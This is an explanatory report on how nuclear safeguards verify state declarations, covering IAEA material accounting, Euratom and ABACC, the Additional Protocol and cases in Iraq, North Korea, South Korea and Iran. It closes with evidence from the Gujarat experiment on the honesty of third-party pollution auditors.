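Safeguards on a new plant begin before any nuclear material arrives. The state sends the IAEA a description of the building, how nuclear material will move through it, and how the operator will measure that material. Inspectors may visit to check whether the building matches the description. The IAEA then divides the plant into material balance areas, zones where the operator can measure all the material that enters and leaves. It also decides where to put its own instruments.

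Once the plant is running, the operator records each batch of material, including its weight, its composition and where it goes. The operator must keep these records for at least five years. The state reports changes in stock to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of each month. Periodically, often once a year, the operator counts and measures all the material on the site, and the state has 30 days to report the result. If the state believes that more than an agreed amount may be missing, it must report this at once.

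Inspectors compare the state's reports with the plant's records, and the records with the material. They can weigh containers, take samples for analysis and check the operator's scales. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras. An inspector who has verified 50 containers of spent fuel can seal them. If the seals are intact a year later and the cameras have recorded nothing unusual, nobody has to open the containers again.

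In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). National authorities have supplied some surveillance cameras that they and the IAEA use jointly. This saves money, but the IAEA has to make sure nobody can alter the pictures before its inspectors see them.

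### What does it mean for material to be unaccounted for?

At the end of the cycle, the IAEA has to state how much material is unaccounted for in each material balance area, and how accurate that figure is. The calculation itself is simple:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships 290 kg and finds 127 kg when it counts its stock at the end:

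120 + 300 − 290 − 127 = 3 kg

According to its books, the plant should have 130 kg of plutonium, but the measured stock is 127 kg. Somebody may have stolen the other 3 kg, but it could also be stuck in the pipes or have gone out with the waste. It may never have existed, if a scale read slightly too high when the plutonium arrived. If the standard deviation of the balance is 2 kg, a plant where nobody has stolen anything will still be off by 3 kg or more, in either direction, in about one year out of seven.

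A result of zero doesn't prove that no material was taken, either. A thief who took 3 kg could record shipments of 293 kg instead of 290, and the books would balance. The IAEA therefore compares what the sender says it shipped with what the recipient says it received. The thief could instead claim a closing stock of 130 kg, and an inspector would have to measure the containers to detect the lie. The accounts are useful in large part because a false entry has to agree with a measurement made somewhere else, often in another country.

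### Eight kilograms out of 8,000

A "significant quantity" is the IAEA's term for the approximate amount of nuclear material from which somebody might be able to make a bomb. For plutonium it is 8 kg, and for highly enriched uranium it is an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. The plutonium figure is higher than the roughly 6 kg in the Nagasaki bomb because it allows for losses in manufacturing.

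At most nuclear sites, good accounts make a loss of this size much easier to detect. A typical power reactor, for example, holds its fuel in numbered assemblies that an inspector can count. Detection is harder at plants that handle material in bulk, as a liquid or powder, because the operator has to measure the material and every measurement has some error.

Consider a plant that extracts 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from spent fuel, which is about what Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to do. The IAEA expects the balance at such a plant to have a standard deviation of around 1% of the plutonium handled:

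8,000 × 0.01 = 80 kg

That is ten significant quantities. If inspectors set their alarm to go off by mistake in only 5% of years when nothing was taken, the alarm threshold would have to be about 132 kg. Taking 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%. For a 95% chance of an alarm, someone would have to take around 263 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs.

The plant could close its books every month instead. It would handle about 667 kg in that time, so the standard deviation would fall to 6.7 kg (ignoring errors in measuring the stock inside the plant), and the alarm would detect a sudden loss of 8 kg about a third of the time. But with a 5% chance of a false alarm each month, an honest plant would have at least one in almost half of all years. A thief could also take two-thirds of a kilogram each month, which is well within the measurement error. Adding the months together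 would help if the errors were random, but much less if a scale always read 1% high, because that looks the same as a slow theft.

Annual accounts would also come too late. The IAEA (2025) aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium within one month. INFCIRC/153 therefore combines accounting with containment and surveillance, meaning the walls, seals, cameras and other instruments that show whether anyone has moved material. A radiation detector at an exit can detect material as it leaves, without having to find a small difference between two large numbers. The IAEA also jointly runs a laboratory at the Rokkasho site, so it can analyze samples without first shipping them to Austria.

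Japan has already had the accounting problem at a smaller plant. In 2003 officials disclosed that the Tokai plant had separated 206 kg less plutonium over 25 years than calculated, a shortfall of about 3%. They later revised the shortfall to 59 kg. Nobody found evidence of theft, but even 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities.

### How much inspection can a state expect?

INFCIRC/153 sets a maximum for routine inspections. A site with no more than 5 kg of plutonium gets at most one a year. A reactor gets at most 50 inspector-days, each of which is one inspector on site for up to eight hours. For a large plutonium plant, the maximum is 30 × √*E* inspector-days, where *E* is the plant's stock or annual throughput in kilograms, whichever is larger. For the plant above:

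30 × √8,000 ≈ 2,680 inspector-days

INFCIRC/153 counts 300 inspector-days as a year's work, so this is about nine inspectors working full time. Because of the square root, a plant that handles twice as much plutonium gets only about 41% more inspection. That makes sense if the inspectors' main job is to check somebody else's measurements, but it would be hard to justify if they had to measure everything themselves.

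The IAEA now plans its work for each state as a whole. Its analysts list the ways the state could obtain material for a bomb and estimate how long each would take. A route that would take two years or less gets more attention than one that would take five. By mid-2025 the IAEA had written or updated plans for 45 states using its latest method, and in almost all of them it expected to do the same amount of fieldwork as before, or less. It consults the state's authority on each plan. This makes sense for arranging visits, but it also gives the state some idea of what the inspectors consider important.

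### Euratom, a shared system for Europe

Plant operators in the European Union report to the European Commission, which passes their accounts on to the IAEA, so member states do not each send their own. The member states belong to the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, which six countries founded by treaty in 1957, before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed. The Commission also has its own inspectors, who have access at any time to any place, data or person they need for the job.

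Euratom, unlike the IAEA, can punish a company directly. The European Commission can issue a warning, withdraw financial help, place the company under outside administration for up to four months or take away its nuclear material. In 2006 it issued a warning to the company running Britain's Sellafield site after a serious leak. A broken pipe had let liquid containing about 160 kg of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities, escape into a sealed concrete chamber. None of the plutonium left the building, and the accounts helped to reveal the leak, but the operator took months to notice it and the plutonium was in the wrong place for most of a year.

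Euratom's inspectors do not work for the country they inspect, so they are more independent than a national authority. But governments outside Europe could see them as Europeans inspecting Europeans. European governments saw little reason for the IAEA to repeat what Euratom had already done. Under an agreement that took effect in 1977, both organizations inspected the same plants, and for years they argued over how much the IAEA could rely on Euratom's work.

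In April 1992 the IAEA and Euratom agreed on the New Partnership Approach. The two organizations plan inspections together, share instruments and laboratories, and try to have one inspector do each job instead of two. Each still draws its own conclusions. Sharing the work allowed the IAEA to cut its inspection days in Europe considerably and use the time elsewhere.

The partnership works only as long as the IAEA can trust readings from Euratom inspectors and shared instruments. Finland's repository for spent fuel will be a demanding test of that trust, because nobody can easily recount the fuel once the operator has buried it deep in the rock. Any mistake or false record made at the surface could be permanent. The IAEA, the Commission, the Finnish authority and the operators are working out the safeguards together, and the IAEA and the Commission are developing software to review the instruments'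 data almost as soon as it arrives.

Members of a shared safeguards system also keep less capacity of their own. When Britain left Euratom in 2020, its nuclear regulator had to take over the nuclear material accounts, recruit and train inspectors, and build a new reporting system, even though Britain had run nuclear plants since the 1950s.

### Brazil and Argentina inspect each other

Brazil and Argentina had less reason than the Europeans to trust each other. Both had military governments in the 1970s, and both secretly worked on enriching uranium. After civilian governments took over, each country's president visited the other's enrichment plant. In 1991 the two countries agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro.

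The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. Most of them have regular jobs in their own country's nuclear sector and work for ABACC only when needed. This arrangement costs little and provides inspectors who understand the plants. They also have a strong motive to look carefully, because a bomb built by the neighbor would threaten their own country first.

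Two neighbors can also agree to inspect each other leniently, particularly if both dislike outside inspectors. To address this concern, Argentina and Brazil signed a four-party agreement with ABACC and the IAEA in December 1991. The IAEA inspects alongside ABACC and reaches its own conclusions, much as it does with Euratom.

ABACC's presence has not always satisfied the IAEA. In 2004 Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its enrichment plant in Resende, saying that it had to protect the design, but IAEA inspectors wanted to see more. The two sides agreed that inspectors could check the pipes and valves around the machines while Brazil kept much of the machinery hidden. The compromise was reasonable, since inspectors can learn a lot from what enters and leaves the centrifuges, but the IAEA had to negotiate for it even though ABACC did its own inspections.

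Brazil's plan to build a nuclear-powered submarine raises a harder problem, because INFCIRC/153 lets a state take material out of safeguards for a military purpose other than weapons. Brazil's agreement has its own provision for submarine fuel. Under INFCIRC/153, the state must tell the IAEA how much material is outside safeguards and what it consists of, but it doesn't have to share classified information about the military use. In June 2026 the IAEA was still discussing arrangements with the states that plan such submarines, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

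ABACC has also contributed to inspection methods. The IAEA has been testing an ABACC technique for sampling uranium hexafluoride, the corrosive compound that enrichment plants use. The technique turns the sample into a solid that is safer to ship.

### When the state's authority is weak

The IAEA publishes little about which national authorities do their job badly. The most detailed public figures come from the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), a confidential report to its Board that later appeared on a law blog. The report does not name most of the states concerned.

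| Problem in 2019 | How common it was |
|---|---|
| The authority had limited ability to check plant operators' figures | 20 states with at least one nuclear facility |
| Plant measurements or accounts showed bias or poor quality | 21 material balance areas |
| National law did not cover all safeguards matters | About a quarter of states, including 10 with a facility |
| The state restricted access to relevant parts of a declared facility | 3 states |
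| The state limited or delayed the approval of inspectors | About a fifth of states |
| The IAEA had to make extra efforts to get questions answered | 21 states |

The first row is the most troubling for a system built on national accounts. In those 20 states, the government could do little more than forward the operator's figures. The reports still arrived in the government's name, but the IAEA was in effect checking the operator with no reliable authority in between.

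At the 21 sites in the second row, the amounts unaccounted for were too large for ordinary measurement error to explain. The IAEA found no sign that anyone had diverted declared material. But poor measurements make it harder to distinguish a small diversion from a mistake, so finding no sign of diversion at one of these sites is weaker evidence than the same finding at a well-run plant.

The IAEA reported in its statement for 2023 that some states had still not set up the accounting system their agreements require. Some authorities lacked legal powers, staff, technical skills or independence from the plants they oversaw.

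States with little or no nuclear material have had an even lighter arrangement. Under the original version of the small quantities protocol, the IAEA suspended most of the usual procedures, including the state's first report of its material and the IAEA's right to inspect. Its Board decided in 2005 that this was a weakness. Thirteen states still had the old version in force in June 2025, and the IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about them. This is more honest than certifying them without information, but the change came about two decades after the Board's decision.

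### Can the IAEA make weak authorities stronger?

A state that wants help with its accounting and control system (SSAC) can ask for an advisory mission called ISSAS, the IAEA Safeguards and SSAC Advisory Service. Experts review the country's laws, accounts, import and export controls, information systems, inspections and staff, and recommend changes. Bolivia and Cameroon each had a mission in the year to June 2025. In the same year the IAEA trained more than 358 people from 147 states.

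A larger program, COMPASS, helps a few countries over several years. Its pilot phase, from 2020 to 2023, covered Guatemala, Jordan, Malaysia, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and Uzbekistan. In January 2024 the IAEA began a second round with Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana. Xinhua reported that the IAEA had completed this round by November 2026. In Bangladesh, for example, trainers held a mock inspection at the country's first nuclear power plant.

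The help seems well designed, since each country gets a plan based on its own weaknesses. But COMPASS has reached only 11 countries in six years and, according to an IAEA progress brief, it depends on donations. The brief gives the number of workshops and training courses and attributes new laws and procedures and better technical capabilities to the pilot, but it does not show whether the countries' accounts became more accurate. The IAEA plans a long-term evaluation, which could compare the measurement errors at each country's plants before and after the program.

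Both forms of help are also voluntary. They suit a government that wants a good authority and can't build one alone, but they won't strengthen an authority that the government, or a powerful state-owned company, prefers to keep weak.

### What has reliance on states saved, and what has it risked?

It is hard to put a total on the savings, because the IAEA has never had to do the states' share of the work. Sampling gives an idea of how large they are. Suppose a store holds 1,000 drums of low-enriched uranium, each with 1.5 kg of uranium-235. The significant quantity for this material is 75 kg of uranium-235, so a thief would have to empty 50 drums. An inspector who can recognize an empty drum needs to test only about 58, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 50:

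1,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/50)) ≈ 58

The operator has measured all 1,000 drums, and the inspector has checked about 6% of them. The inspector saves much less work with plutonium. If each of 1,000 cans held 2 kg, a thief would need only four, and the inspector would have to test about 527. A thief who took a little from every can would be even harder to catch, because the inspector would need precise measurements rather than a quick test. Relying on the state's accounts therefore saves the most work on the least dangerous material, which makes up most of the world's nuclear material.

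The saving also depends on the state's list. Inspectors can choose 58 drums at random only because somebody has numbered and recorded all of them. The state pays for that work. The IAEA could hardly afford to do it, since its budget has not kept up with the amount of material under safeguards. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* describes a rising workload and continuing budget constraints even with the present division of labor.

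Under this arrangement, a state can halt much of the system by withdrawing its share of the work. After Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran stopped providing reports on the affected plants and their material. The IAEA (2026) warned Iran in January 2026 that, without reports and access, it could not conclude that nobody had diverted declared material. The European Union noted that June that the IAEA had drawn no conclusion for 2025 about the material previously declared at several of Iran's plants. By then, the one month within which the IAEA aims to detect a diversion had long passed.

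Everyone could see that Iran had stopped reporting. A state that keeps sending false reports that look in order is more dangerous. INFCIRC/153 handles such reports fairly well when the material is somewhere in the accounts, because inspectors can weigh it or compare it with another country's records, but it is poor at detecting material the state never declared, as the IAEA learned when it discovered Iraq's secret weapons program.

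## What did the Additional Protocol add when state declarations failed?

Iraq put its declared nuclear material under IAEA safeguards in 1972. For years inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad about twice a year to check its reactor fuel, and none was missing. In other buildings at Tuwaitha, and at sites the inspectors did not know about, thousands of Iraqis were trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. Their main method was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned as inefficient, so few people outside Iraq were looking for it.

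Iraq's nuclear program ran mostly on uranium missing from the accounts that inspectors checked, so they found nothing suspicious in them. The IAEA had a duty to cover all of Iraq's nuclear material, declared or not. But its routine inspectors could go only to agreed points at declared sites, and it had never used its power to request a special inspection to look for undeclared sites. It discovered the scale of the program only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing trucks carrying uranium enrichment equipment away from a site.

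After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash program to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel and make a bomb. The war interrupted this work, but visits six months apart might not have exposed it in time.

### How samples exposed North Korea

North Korea's first report to the IAEA, in May 1992, was false too, but inspectors found that out within months. North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990, from damaged fuel rods. Inspectors wiped surfaces at the plant in Yongbyon with cloths and took samples of the plutonium and the waste.

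Chemists who separate plutonium also remove americium-241, which then builds up again because plutonium-241 decays into it with a half-life of about 14 years. The ratio of the two therefore shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. About 5% of the plutonium-241 decays in the first year after separation, 9% within two years and 14% within three. If North Korea had separated everything in 1990, all the samples should have given roughly the same date. Instead, they pointed to several separations between 1989 and 1991, and the plutonium did not match the waste it had supposedly come from. There was probably more plutonium, though the samples could not show how much.

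American satellite photographs showed two places where North Korea might have hidden the rest of the waste. In February 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which called on the country to comply but imposed no sanctions. Inspectors never examined the sites, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

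### Old powers and new ones

The IAEA could correct some of its weaknesses without a new treaty. It could take samples at places its inspectors already visited, study satellite images and ask for plans of new plants sooner. Under the original rule, known as Code 3.1, a state normally had to send design information no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived, by which time the plant might be almost finished. The modified code requires this information as soon as the state decides to build. In 2002, an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran could argue that it was not yet obliged to declare the plant, because it had not accepted the modified code.

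For other measures, the IAEA needed additional legal authority. Governments negotiated the *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (INFCIRC/540), which the IAEA's Board approved in May 1997. A state that adopts the protocol keeps its existing safeguards agreement and takes on the protocol's duties as well.

Most of the new declarations concern things that contain no nuclear material. Someone who wants to enrich uranium needs centrifuges, and a factory can make thousands of those before any uranium is involved. The protocol therefore covers the manufacture of key equipment, such as the tubes that spin inside a centrifuge. The state must also declare:

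- research on the nuclear fuel cycle that it funds, authorizes or controls, even if nobody uses nuclear material in it;
- uranium mines and the plants that concentrate the ore;
- every building on a nuclear site, including its use and contents;
- exports of specialized nuclear equipment and, if the IAEA asks, imports; and
- general plans for developing its fuel cycle over the next ten years.

The duty is weaker for private research. A government only has to make "every reasonable effort" to report projects on enrichment or on extracting plutonium if it has no part in them.

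The trade reports let the IAEA compare one government's declaration with another's. If Germany reports selling centrifuge parts to a country with no declared enrichment plant, the IAEA can ask the buyer to confirm the import and explain what the parts are for. This works only for trade that governments know about. In the early 2000s, a factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts that a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan was sending to Libya. The company said it did not know their purpose. An honest government could have left the factory out of its declaration because nobody had told it what the factory was making.

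### Going to places the state did not choose

Complementary access lets the IAEA visit places beyond those open to routine inspection. The agency can use it on a nuclear site to look for undeclared material or activities, or elsewhere to resolve an inconsistency in what the state has declared. It normally has to give at least 24 hours' notice. If inspectors are already at a site for another reason, they need to give only two hours' notice to visit any other building there, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021). Under such a rule, inspectors at Iraq's Tuwaitha site in the 1980s could have asked to see neighboring buildings the same day.

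The protocol allows access beyond declared locations to "[a]ny location specified by the Agency", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. The purpose of that access is to take environmental samples. A state that cannot provide it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA in another way, such as letting inspectors sample nearby. The IAEA may not check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", and it usually has to let the state explain an inconsistency before asking to visit. Governments wanted these limits so that the wider declarations would not lead to routine inspection of every mine and laboratory.

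An environmental sample is often a cotton cloth that an inspector has wiped across a floor or a ventilation duct. Enrichment plants release tiny particles of uranium, and a laboratory can measure how enriched a single particle is, even if it weighs only a few trillionths of a gram. Such particles are hard to clean up. In 2003 Iran kept inspectors from sampling a workshop in Tehran, the Kalaye Electric Company, for months while it renovated the site, but the samples still showed enriched uranium. Iran went further at Lavisan-Shian, another site in Tehran, where it razed the buildings and removed soil before inspectors arrived in 2004 and found no nuclear material.

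The IAEA still depends on the host government for access to sites. In the United States, inspectors can enter a private site under the protocol only after the US government has given written notice to the owner, operator, occupant or person in charge, according to the statute as CounselStack reproduces it. The protocol gives the IAEA a right against the state, which needs its own law to enforce that right against a company.

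### Managed access

A company that makes centrifuge parts has good reasons to keep strangers away from its machines, because competitors and governments that want nuclear weapons would like to see them. Under managed access, a state can restrict what inspectors see in order to protect commercial secrets, keep weapons-related knowledge from spreading, or meet safety and security rules. The state might cover a machine, turn off a screen or lead inspectors along a fixed route.

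The restrictions must not prevent the IAEA from giving "credible assurance" that the location contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. For example, to find out whether a factory that makes centrifuge tubes has also been running centrifuges, inspectors do not need to learn which alloy it uses or how it shapes the metal. They could leave the machines covered, take samples from the floor and check whether the building has the pipes and power supply that enrichment would require.

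A cover can hide a violation as well as a trade secret, so the state has to offer another way to answer the inspectors' question, and the inspectors have to judge whether it is good enough. Brazil and the inspectors reached a similar bargain over the panels at Resende without a protocol, but the talks took months. A state that is hiding something could use such talks to gain time, which is harder to do when the two sides have agreed in advance on what to cover at a sensitive site.

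### What the broader conclusion means

If a state has only a safeguards agreement, the IAEA can normally conclude only that declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. If the state also has an Additional Protocol, the IAEA can conclude that *all* its nuclear material did. To draw this "broader conclusion", it must have found no sign that the state diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country.

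Figures for 2024 from the IAEA and JAEA, Japan's national nuclear research and development institute, show how many states with comprehensive safeguards agreements were in each position.

| Position of the state in 2024 | Number of states | What the IAEA concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol in force, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Protocol in force, evaluation continuing | 61 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
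| No protocol in force | 31 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Original small quantities protocol | 15 | Nothing |

By June 2025, the IAEA counted 144 states with an Additional Protocol in force, 138 of them with comprehensive safeguards agreements. Guinea and Somalia joined in 2026, according to the European Union, bringing the total to at least 146. For 2025, the IAEA again drew the broader conclusion for 75 states, while 63 were still under evaluation. It again could not draw the conclusion for Ukraine because the war kept inspectors from some declared material, which shows that a state can miss out through no fault of its own.

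The broader conclusion changes how the IAEA inspects the material it already knows about. Making a bomb from spent reactor fuel requires first extracting the plutonium in a special plant. If the IAEA is confident that a country has no such hidden plant, it can take up to a year to detect missing spent fuel instead of three months. A country with 20 reactors might previously have had four visits to each, or 80 a year. With one annual visit to each and a one-in-five chance of an extra one at short notice, it would have about 24. This approach is called integrated safeguards, and 71 of the 75 states were under it in 2024. Japan has had the broader conclusion every year since 2004, according to the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna's *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント*.

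Confidence in the conclusion should depend on how well the IAEA finds hidden programs. Suppose that five of 100 states have one. If the IAEA detects signs of 80% of them, it will clear 96 states, of which one is cheating. If it detects only 20%, it will clear 99, of which four are cheating. In the second case, a cleared state still has about a 4% chance of cheating, barely below the original 5%. Nobody can measure the real detection rate, because nobody knows how many programs the IAEA has missed. Wrongly clearing a state would also weaken checks on its declared fuel, because the IAEA would have cut its inspections of that fuel.

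### Did the protocol bring South Korea's experiments to light?

South Korea's Additional Protocol took effect in February 2004. That August, while preparing its first declaration under the protocol, the government told the IAEA about experiments it had never reported. In 2000, scientists at a state research institute in Daejeon had used lasers to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium, to an average of roughly 10% and a peak of 77%. Inspectors also investigated a 1982 experiment in which scientists had separated a small amount of plutonium.

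The enriched uranium came to less than a millionth of a significant quantity, and the government maintained that the scientists had acted without its knowledge. The IAEA's director general called the failure to report the work a matter of serious concern. That November, the Board noted South Korea's cooperation and did not find the country in non-compliance. Some critics thought this lenient compared with the pressure on Iran at the time. The IAEA first drew the broader conclusion for South Korea in 2008.

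The Additional Protocol was probably much of the reason South Korea disclosed its enrichment experiments. South Korea had always been required to report the uranium it used, but had not done so, and it had refused earlier IAEA requests for access to its laser facilities. Under the protocol, it had to declare the enrichment research itself, and inspectors would soon be able to take samples in the laboratory. Anyone who knew about the experiments could expect uranium particles in those samples to reveal them.

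This was a fairly easy test, though, because South Korea is a democracy that depends on foreign trade and on its alliance with the United States, and the scientists had stopped the work years before. Confessing to 0.2 grams embarrassed the government somewhat, while a state with a real weapons program would have had to give up the program. Such a state could also have declined to adopt the protocol, which is voluntary. Brazil, for example, has long declined to sign one, arguing that the nuclear-armed states should do more to disarm first.

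### What happened when Iran stopped applying the protocol?

Iran signed a protocol in December 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the terms provisionally until February 2006, and again from January 2016 under its nuclear deal with the United States and other powers. It stopped in February 2021 on its parliament's orders, after almost three years of American sanctions, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Iran also stopped applying the modified Code 3.1 that month.

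In 2019 and 2020, inspectors used complementary access under the Additional Protocol to take samples at Turquzabad and Varamin, two places Iran had not declared, and found uranium particles. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concluded that these two sites and Lavisan-Shian had been part of an undeclared nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran never gave an explanation that the IAEA found credible. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

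The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) shows how quickly the rest of the system then failed. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to resume, and inspectors returned to many of the undamaged sites. But on November 20 the Board demanded more information about the uranium, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day. The United States and Israel began further attacks on February 28, 2026. That June, after Washington and Tehran had signed a memorandum on ending the war, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi expected inspections to go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). By late August, Iran was refusing to open the bombed sites until it had agreed on rules for wartime inspections,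 according to *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

Before the first attacks, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA cannot say where it is now. Satellite images showed regular traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of it, but not what the vehicles were carrying. The IAEA also does not know the location of a fourth enrichment plant, also at Isfahan, which Iran declared in June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit it on the day the strikes began, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026).

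The Board's one remaining step was to report Iran to the Security Council. According to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement by four Western powers, the IAEA's statute required the Board to do so after the finding of June 2025, but the Board waited more than a year to give Iran time. It voted 23 to 3 for the report on September 9, 2026. After the Board last reported Iran, in 2006, the Council ordered the country to halt some of its nuclear work and then imposed sanctions. The Arms Control Association considers a similar response unlikely in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), because Russia and China voted against the report and can veto any action.

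Little has changed since. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr in the three months before the Board's November meeting. On November 30, Iran was still rejecting demands for access to the bombed sites and asking the IAEA to condemn the attacks, according to ANI's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026).

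Some of Iran's objections are genuine. It argues that inspections cannot go ahead while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear sites again, and it worries about who will see the information that inspectors collect. The four Western powers answer that the IAEA sees no technical obstacle to a visit and that Iran's safeguards obligations are not negotiable. They are probably right about the law. But two IAEA member states bombed plants that Iran had declared. Any government can see that a declared site is also a target, which gives it a reason to declare less that the IAEA cannot remove.

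### Correct and complete

The IAEA's Board wants assurance of the "correctness and completeness" of Iran's declarations. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Iraq's declared fuel was where Iraq had reported it, so that part of its declaration was correct, but the declaration was far from complete.

Inspectors can test a list's correctness by sampling from it. In the earlier example, testing 58 of 1,000 drums gave a 95% chance of finding a theft of 50. If the state had instead kept 50 extra drums off the list, inspectors could test all 1,000 and learn nothing about the extra 50. Similarly, checking every data center on a host state's list would tell inspectors nothing about any the state had left off.

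Inspectors are more likely to detect hidden nuclear work when it involves something the state has declared. North Korea showed inspectors plutonium whose chemistry was inconsistent with its declaration. Iraq kept most of its secret program separate from its declared fuel, so checking that fuel did not reveal the program. The Additional Protocol gives the IAEA more places to look for inconsistencies. A state hiding an enrichment plant must now also hide the research, the centrifuge factory and the imported parts, and leave no uranium particles for inspectors to find. It can still succeed if it does all of this and nobody informs on it. Several of the most important discoveries came from outside the safeguards system, including when Iranian exiles revealed Natanz and when a war exposed Iraq's program.

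## How reliable are private firms that check others for a regulator?

A data center operator may lose a large contract by reporting a customer, a financial risk that an IAEA inspector doesn't face when reporting a state. Many other industries rely on private checkers, such as factory auditors and banks, that have a similar conflict of interest. In a few cases, researchers have measured how honest the checkers are by repeating their work or posing as customers. The checkers mostly did poorly, but one experiment also found that the same auditors could become much more honest when the terms of their work changed.

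### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

That experiment took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit an environmental audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Under the original system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Safeguards on paper included a rule that an audit firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certification for filing false reports.

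Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator in 2009 and 2010 to test a different system in an experiment covering 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 under the old one. To check the plants' actual pollution, engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to a sample of plants in both groups soon after the auditors had been, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.

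Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Many auditors had evidently made up numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant cost around 40,000, so auditors could hardly have been taking all the measurements. Across all the pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that the plant complied.

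Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. The engineers rechecked a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

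False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. Better auditors joining the new system can't be the only reason, because audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one. Some cheating probably continued, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

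Rechecking one reading in five may not sound like much, but the risk to a habitual cheat adds up quickly. If an auditor falsified ten readings and the engineers picked readings independently, the chance that they would recheck at least one of the ten was

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

The plants also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from a research center that specializes in randomized trials. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer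 than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reporting because a few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction in pollution shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Pay may have mattered, since auditors in the new system reported noticeably more pollution as soon as the bonuses began. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that auditors and engineers might eventually collude. In a typical year, around 30% of plants in both groups submitted no audit, and improving the auditors doesn't solve the problem of plants refusing to be audited.

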